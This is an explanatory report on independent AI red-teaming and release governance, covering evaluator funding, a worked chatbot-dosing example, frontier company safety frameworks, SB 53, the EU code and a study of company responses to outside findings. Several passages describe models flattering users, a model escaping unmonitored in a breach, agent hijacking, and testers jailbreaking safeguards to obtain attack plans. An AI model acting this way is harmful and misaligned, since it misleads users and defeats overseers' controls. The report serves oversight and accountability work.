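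Some laws and codes now require outside testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). These requirements make it harder for developers to refuse all outside scrutiny, but a developer could still give an auditor too little information to reach a conclusion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that auditors be allowed to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information.

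### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator can get its resources from fees, free use of a developer's models, grants or taxes, and each source can create different pressures. A developer can stop hiring an evaluator that displeases it, or withdraw free use of its models, which matters because large-scale testing is expensive. Adan and colleagues therefore treat an evaluator that relies on credits from an AI or cloud provider as having only partial control over its resources, and one with a charitable grant as having full control for as long as the grant lasts.

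That distinction is useful, but a grant can also create pressure. A non-profit whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may have a reason to stress alarming findings, just as a contractor has a reason to stress reassuring ones. A government institute may feel pressure to support its country's AI industry. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that disclosure and recusal can help with financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

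Gujarat's central fund suggests a way to weaken the link between payment and results. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluators and pay them from it. Developers would then be unable to reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Someone would also have to check the evaluators' work, as in Gujarat, because a secure income does not make them search carefully.

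The new legal requirements do not necessarily go that far. Under the Illinois law, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, the developer hires the auditor. Gujarat's old system worked the same way, and it too had rules against false reports. Unless lawmakers or regulators also control how auditors are chosen, paid and checked, a mandatory audit could give developers a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

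## How findings enter release and risk decisions

A company may still launch a product with a flaw that an independent tester has truthfully reported. This may be the right decision, or it may happen without anyone really deciding to accept the flaw, depending on how people handle the finding before launch.

### One finding, from first report to signature

Suppose a regional health service is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines in the national language and a minority dialect. A pharmacist on the red team, who grew up speaking the dialect, uses it to ask how much paracetamol to give a feverish 18-month-old, leaving out the word "months" as speakers often do when they mean a small child. The chatbot interprets the age as 18 years and recommends an adult dose.

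A second tester tries to reproduce the failure by sending the same message 20 times to the version due for launch, which gives the adult dose 14 times. When the tester adds the word "months", the answer is right all 20 times, so the missing word is probably the cause. If the service skipped this step, its engineers could spend a week on an error that only an older version made, or dismiss a real flaw as a fluke.

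The chatbot failed 14 times out of 20, or 70 percent, on a single message that a red-teamer wrote to cause trouble. Managers cannot tell from that rate how far the problem extends. The service's evaluation team, which took no part in the search, therefore draws a separate sample of 400 questions about children's doses that parents had asked in the dialect on a telephone helpline. The chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 24 cases, or 6 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4 to 9 percent).

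The clinical safety lead reads the 24 answers and judges that nine could put a child in hospital. The product manager estimates from helpline records that 5,000 of the 600,000 questions about doses each year are in the dialect. At a failure rate of 6 percent, the system would give about 300 dangerous answers a year, including about 110 that could put a child in hospital. Without the severity rating, engineers might give the flaw no more priority than misspelt drug names. A manager who had no estimate of exposure could set it aside because few people speak the dialect.

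Before testing began, the service's board had set a limit for each language of one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions about doses. The dialect's failure rate is 60 times that limit. If no other user got a dangerous answer, the overall rate would be 300 in 600,000, or one in 2,000, and the chatbot would have passed if the limit had applied to the average across languages. If the board had waited for the results before choosing a limit, managers with a launch date to meet would have had a reason to prefer the average. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists setting such thresholds among the minimum steps for developers, and recommends checking them before any decision to go ahead.

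The product manager then proposes a response, and the clinical safety lead has to agree to it. Avoiding the risk, one of the four responses NIST lists, would mean dropping the dialect, but parents would then write in a language they know less well and might make other mistakes. The two settle on mitigation, so the chatbot will ask for the child's weight and age in months before giving any child's dose. If nobody made this choice deliberately, an engineer might patch only the one sentence in the report.

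In the retest, the pharmacist attacks the repaired version, and the evaluation team runs 3,000 new questions, most of them written for this test by dialect speakers. One answer gives a dangerous dose. That failure rate is below the board's limit, but the result is also consistent with a true rate of about one in 540, nearly twice the limit. Without the retest, the service would have only the engineers' assurance that the repair worked.

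A risk manager records the question that failed, an estimate that about two dangerous answers a year will remain, possibly nine, and the options that the team rejected. Barrett and colleagues also recommend documenting the options and the reasons for the choice. Without this record, a team adding a second dialect next year could easily repeat the mistake.

The medical director, who neither built nor tested the chatbot and would be accountable if a child died, decides whether to launch it. The director approves the launch in the national language but requires a pharmacist to check every child's dose in the dialect until the team has run another 3,000 questions. If none of these produces a failure, the top of the confidence interval will fall just below the limit. If nobody had been responsible for approving the launch, the chatbot would have gone live on the scheduled date by default.

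### Who should be able to stop a launch

The main reason to separate testers from deciders is that a decision needs information testers usually lack. The pharmacist who found the flaw didn't know how many parents use the dialect, or how long they wait on the telephone without a chatbot. Testers also have a stake in their own findings, so one who can block a launch may exaggerate a flaw, or play it down to avoid blame for the delay. Build teams may also become less open, as in Feffer and colleagues' warning about treating a red-team exercise as an audit.

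The opposing view is that a company can easily ignore a red team that has no power to delay a release. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company wrote the following month that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days.

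This supports the opposing view only in part. The testers had an impression, with no failure rate or clear description of the problem, and OpenAI was weighing it against figures from real users. A more precise finding might have stopped the launch without a veto. Still, OpenAI concluded that its process was at fault and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the figures looked good.

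There are several options between a red team that only advises and one that can stop any release. One is a right to escalate, which lets a tester take a finding past the product manager to someone with less interest in the launch date. Anthropic has such a channel for suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Staff can report anonymously and choose between recipients, and if the complaint concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company also promises to protect staff who report from retaliation. However, the channel doesn't cover a tester who thinks a release is unwise but accepts that the policy permits it.

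Another option is to require the decision-maker to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date, with reasons and their name. This doesn't stop a launch, but an executive may hesitate to sign a weak reason that investigators could read after an accident. David, the auditor whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, would also have learned what happened to his prompts. Anthropic does part of this by sending internal criticism of its risk reports to the chief executive and later to the board, though its policy does not require an answer to each objection. The weakness of this option is that busy executives may reply with a standard paragraph.

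A company could also let the red team veto a release only when the failure rate exceeds a limit set in advance. The pharmacist could then have stopped the dialect version when the failure rate was 6 percent, but not after the retest. Executives would still make the difficult judgements but could not overrule clear results. This would give them more reason to argue for a lax limit or an easy test, so someone outside the product team should set both. Someone other than the red team should also measure the failure rate, because testers could otherwise trigger their own veto by picking a few prompts likely to cause failures.

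These options can be combined, and the written reply is the easiest to justify because it takes so little effort. A veto makes most sense for severe, measurable harms, such as dangerous doses. The case for all of them rests on reasoning and anecdotes, since no published study seems to compare them.

### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three companies have each published a framework for deciding whether their most capable models are safe enough. All three frameworks concentrate on very severe harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A finding that a model gives the wrong dose in a minority dialect would probably fall outside all three. The companies handle such findings under other policies, which these documents describe only briefly.

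On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, as current. OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach, and a newer governance framework that applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to legal duties. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April.

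| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of red-team results | Test of safeguards, reported with other evidence every three to six months | Check on automated tests, alongside expert advice and outside evaluations | Test of safeguards when estimating residual risk |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |
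| When results are ambiguous | Written argument about the risk, sometimes with extra precautions | Has treated the model as over the threshold | Early alert, then closer assessment |

OpenAI uses automated tests first because it can run them on every model. These tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities. The company also considers red-teaming by human experts when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind uses red-teaming mainly to test whether attackers could get around safeguards. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, Google DeepMind also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

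Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Checking whether the team has met this goal would provide a comparison of internal and external testers, which the evidence on independence lacks, and Anthropic could publish the results.

Anthropic specifies most clearly who makes the decisions. Its experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders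 from across the company makes recommendations, which senior leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees this process.

Google DeepMind does not name the people in its "governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and finds little external accountability. The criticism is fair because outsiders cannot tell whether the people who accept a risk are the same people who want the model released. At all three companies, the testers do not make the final decision.

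### Unclear results and rival companies

OpenAI has the most cautious written rule for unclear results. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In December 2025 it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. A rule like this makes the developer bear the consequences of uncertainty, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

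When Anthropic has been unsure whether a model crossed a risk threshold, it has sometimes responded by publishing more documentation. In February 2026, its policy required extra safety arguments for models that could automate much of its own research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that month that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Readers could then examine the reasoning, but Anthropic alone had decided to release the model despite its doubts.

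Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company change a limit after seeing the result, which the health service's board had ruled out.

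Reassuring results need caution too, because they depend on how hard the testers tried. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated those abilities was low. OpenAI now treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get it to do.

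Rivals' behaviour can also change a release decision. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

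OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Google DeepMind likewise considers a release less risky if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public.

Judging a model's risk against what competitors have already released makes some sense, since some of the harm might happen anyway, and a company that pauses alone may only lose customers to a less careful one. But each release then makes the next one easier to justify, and no company has to show that the total risk is acceptable. If two red teams found the same flaw in the same model six months apart, only the first finding might stop a launch, because a competitor had released something similar in between. Anthropic's policy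 at least requires the company to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

### Two models released under stricter conditions

Companies publish test results and decisions, but they seldom show how a particular red-team finding affected a release decision. The clearest cases concern misuse, and in both cases below, red-teaming was only part of the testing.

In May 2025 Anthropic was testing whether Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The results were more worrying than for earlier models. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold, though it had not established this either. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, called ASL-3, which included filters to block help with such weapons and stronger security against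 theft. Anthropic ran the process, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence in August 2026 that it might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, its highest level. The company paused work on Astra, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also stopped about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards because Astra was its first model at this level. It has since released the model.

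OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new safeguards, the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it is impossible to know whether the test results alone would have led to the same delay. The break-in also exposed a weakness in the earlier decisions. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although the monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing power.

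That experience may lead to earlier decisions. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. A red-team finding could then stop a model's training before it was complete.

Other decisions are harder to link to a particular finding. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes AI tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that the company was then using a new model heavily in-house that was more capable than the one it had released. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports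 that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Executives can evidently stop releases before a model crosses a threshold, but only if they are willing to do so.

### What the law requires in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to release a model.

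By the time a new model comes out, the developer must also publish a report on it. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of any outside evaluators, according to TensorFeed, a site for software developers. The developer does not have to publish every red-team finding, and it can withhold details to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A failure that a red team provokes in a test would not usually count as such an incident.

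SB 53 makes these promises firmer, but less than TensorFeed argues. TensorFeed contrasts the law with voluntary frameworks, which a company can edit the night before a launch. Under SB 53, a company can still relax a limit just before a release, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change. But it would break the law if it kept the limit in its published framework and ignored it, or made a false statement about its risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation.

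The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, compare their results with it, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. METR (2025) has written an example framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, that follows the same stages of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them.

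Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with the test results and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary. Under its governance framework, for example, OpenAI records why it accepts a model's risks and which foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement, such as further training or a serious incident. Every six months, it considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can decide not to if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

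| | California, SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The largest developers, by law | Companies that sign |
| Who sees the test results | The public, in summary | The AI Office in detail, the public at most in summary |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The company | The company |
| Duty to hold back a model that exceeds it | Only if the company's own framework includes one | Yes, until further measures make the risk acceptable |

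Under both systems, a company chooses its own limit, and a lenient one can satisfy the rules. How much this matters depends on whether anyone outside the company can check its reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so any weakness in California's checks could also appear there.

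## What companies did after outside evaluators reported risks

Company frameworks and AI laws set out what should happen when testers find a serious risk. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what companies did when the testers were outsiders. They report that 86 percent of the significant risks had no adequate public response. That figure covers only public responses, so it is not the share of risks that companies ignored.

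### From 1,120 findings to 179

The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026 on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports. The study covers outside evaluations in general, so some findings may come from benchmarks rather than red-teaming.

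Many findings don't call for a response. An evaluator may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or describe a weakness without naming the model. The researchers therefore kept only adverse results from actual tests where a reader could identify the model or its developer. The problem also had to be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' public safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, which the researchers call "trackable".

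Using the developers' own frameworks is fair to them because the frameworks cover risks they have said they take seriously. But the frameworks concentrate on very severe harms, so the study provides little evidence about how companies respond to more ordinary failures, such as the regional bias that testers found in the Singapore exercise.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if it was proportionate to the risk and the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

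| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 | |
| Adverse, traceable and a credible hazard | 211 | 19% |
| Significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| No qualifying company response | 154 | 86% |

The filter for significant risk removed 32 of the 211 findings, but it makes only a modest difference to the result. With those findings included, the share without a response would be between 73 percent (154 of 211), if companies had responded to all 32, and 88 percent (186 of 211), if they had responded to none.

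The researchers also looked for effects on public policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19 percent), but only one case involved binding action. The public record therefore suggests that governments seldom forced companies to act on these findings.

### Two findings put through the rules

Two cases show how the study's rules work and where a coder has to use judgement. The codings of both cases come from this report, not the study.

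In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many harmful requests) against the company's monitoring systems. OpenAI then strengthened the monitoring and tested it against those jailbreaks.

This is an adverse result from a test of a named developer, and OpenAI's frameworks cover biological misuse, so it should pass the filters. A coder would probably record a response, because OpenAI published a specific mitigation and credited UK AISI. However, the study starts from evaluators' reports, and the institute's own announcement referred readers to the OpenAI and Anthropic websites for the companies' accounts. If the institute never published these jailbreaks as its own finding, they would not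 be among the 1,120, even though OpenAI acted on them.

The second case came too late to be included in the study. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the platforms produced information for a bombing designed to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards responded every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got round them with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

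A coder would have to decide whether the developers are identifiable. GAO names all four platforms but labels the results A to D, so readers know that each platform produced a plan but not which plan came from which platform. The harm looks severe enough, although GAO notes that the information was not new. The platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months, and a company could argue that this adds less risk than a new discovery would.

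The companies' response is easier to classify. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) quotes GAO's summary that company officials generally said they "will continue to improve the safety of their platforms". That promise names no mitigation, so it would not count as answering the finding. The finding would be recorded as unanswered even if one of the companies has since blocked the techniques without announcing it.

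### How many of the 154 did companies really ignore?

A company can have good reasons to fix a flaw without announcing it. A detailed account might help attackers, and engineers may repair many related weaknesses with a single change. AI flaws also have less of a public record than ordinary software flaws, which often receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE. In its policy on assigning these numbers, OpenAI says it will try to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the policy excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour, which people are supposed to report through separate channels.

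Requiring attribution also leaves out some repairs. A company might announce that its new model resists jailbreaks better without mentioning the university whose report prompted the work. Or it might have already known about the flaw, in which case crediting the university would be wrong. The sealed lists of known failures suggested earlier for public exercises would show how often companies already knew. Without the attribution rule, though, coders would have to guess which improvements were due to a report, and they would count some coincidental improvements as responses to one.

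Companies had less than four months to respond to a finding published in August 2026 before the study appeared, and a response that required retraining a model could take longer.

The size of the error depends on how many repairs go unpublished. For a rough estimate, suppose that each of the 25 documented responses fixed a flaw and that companies publish a credited account of half the repairs they make. They would then have repaired 50 of the 179 flaws and left 129, or 72 percent, unrepaired.

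| Share of repairs that companies publish and credit | Implied repairs | Findings left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 86% |
| Half | 50 | 72% |
| A quarter | 100 | 44% |
| A fifth | 125 | 30% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. It would be surprising if companies had kept nearly all their repairs quiet, since promptly fixing a dangerous flaw makes them look responsible. But it is quite possible that they quietly fixed about 65 of the 154, or 42 percent, which would be enough to bring the total repaired to more than half of the flaws.

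Other errors would make the record look better than it is. The study counts documented mitigations, and a company can document one that doesn't work. Some adverse findings also never reach the public. Charnock, Casper and colleagues note that developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a public summary, and that this can delay publication or lead to context being omitted. Four companies let METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval, but the report still omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

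Doing nothing may also be the right response to a weak finding. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI stressed the gap between how models perform in controlled safety assessments and how they behave in real use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. If a test hardly resembled the product, a company could reasonably decline to change the product in response. But under the study's definition, a careful public rebuttal is not a mitigation, so it would count the same as silence. Coding rebuttals separately would show how often companies disagree with a finding and how often they don't answer.

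OpenAI's playbook came out before the study, and no company seems to have replied publicly to the study. For now, the 86 percent figure is strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a serious finding, but much weaker evidence that companies usually fail to act.

### Repairs that companies have published

Published repairs show that outside testing can lead a company to change its product quickly. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections would block their use. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks the AI into following an attacker's instructions.

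The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

This is good evidence that an outside team found something OpenAI had missed, and that the company acted on it. The attack required expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, which CAISI's team had, and this fits the argument for mixed teams. But in its account, OpenAI didn't explain what it changed or mention a retest by CAISI. Taking over one person's session also may not be severe enough to count as a catastrophic harm under the frameworks, so the study might have excluded one of the fastest repairs on record.

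From the start, the UK institute's work with OpenAI included retesting. The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

In response, OpenAI changed some of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of its classifiers, the models that flag harmful content. It also closed configuration gaps that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, which blocking only the reported prompts would not have done.

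According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker who did the same would probably have been banned.

That is more useful than an assurance that the company has improved its safeguards, because it describes how the attacker's task changed. However, OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after the repairs, and it reports that "some" of the vulnerability reports led to each kind of fix without accounting for all of them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must test models with and without their safeguards, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the safeguards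 help. Judging a repair requires a similar comparison. If an attack succeeded 60 percent of the time before the repair and 5 percent afterwards, the two figures together would show readers how much the repair helped against that attack.

The evaluators' own public statements are brief. NIST wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had described concrete security improvements resulting from CAISI's work and, like the UK institute, referred readers to the companies' posts. Both institutes endorsed the general claim that their work led to fixes, but let the companies choose which fixes to describe. The companies' accounts probably cover some of the best cases, since a company has little reason to write about a report it did not act on.

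### How a drug inspection leads to a repair

The Belfer Center researchers also compared outside AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies could respond to findings more consistently if there were formal mechanisms, modelled on those industries, for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. In US drug manufacturing, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a regular procedure for each step after a finding.

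If an FDA investigator finds that a factory repeats failed purity tests until a batch passes, without looking into the failures, the investigator lists this on a form called Form 483 and gives it to the managers at the end of the inspection. Other officials decide whether the factory complies with the law, and the form states that its observations are not the agency's final decision.

The factory has no legal duty to answer the form, but it has a strong reason to do so. If a reply arrives within 15 business days, the agency will normally consider it before deciding whether to send a warning letter. A good reply would explain why staff repeated the tests, what the factory will change and by when, and what it will do about batches it has already sold.

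If the violations are serious and the reply is inadequate, the agency can send a warning letter, which it publishes. In the letter, the agency asks for another written response, usually within 15 working days. It may also refuse to approve new drugs made at the factory until the problem is corrected, so managers who only promise to do better risk losing money.

The agency issues a close-out letter only after it has verified the corrections; a promise to make them isn't enough. It often verifies them by inspecting the factory again, which can also reveal whether staff have gone back to repeating tests. Outsiders can see both the warning letter and the close-out letter, so they don't have to guess from the company's silence whether it fixed the problems.

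Under the rules for drug makers, the four AI companies could not have closed a warning letter with the general promise they gave GAO. They would have had to explain which safeguards they had changed, and GAO or another tester would have repeated the test. Existing AI rules don't reliably lead to this kind of follow-up, even after real incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not consider the Hugging Face break-in serious enough to trigger the state's reporting duty.

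*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a similar sequence for AI. The company would send a written account of its corrections and the reasons for them to the evaluator and to the public body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the corrections had not caused related problems elsewhere. That check matters more for a language model than for a factory, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it answers others. The public body would see the full record, while other parties would receive only the findings relevant to them and anonymous information about recurring failures.

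An AI regulator would have more trouble than a drug regulator deciding which findings a company must answer. A drug investigator can compare a factory with written manufacturing rules, but no equally settled rules exist for how a chatbot should behave, and testers can produce almost unlimited failures. The regulator could reasonably start with the study's filters. Over three and a half years, 179 findings passed them, or about one a week for the whole industry, which is few enough for companies to answer each one in writing.
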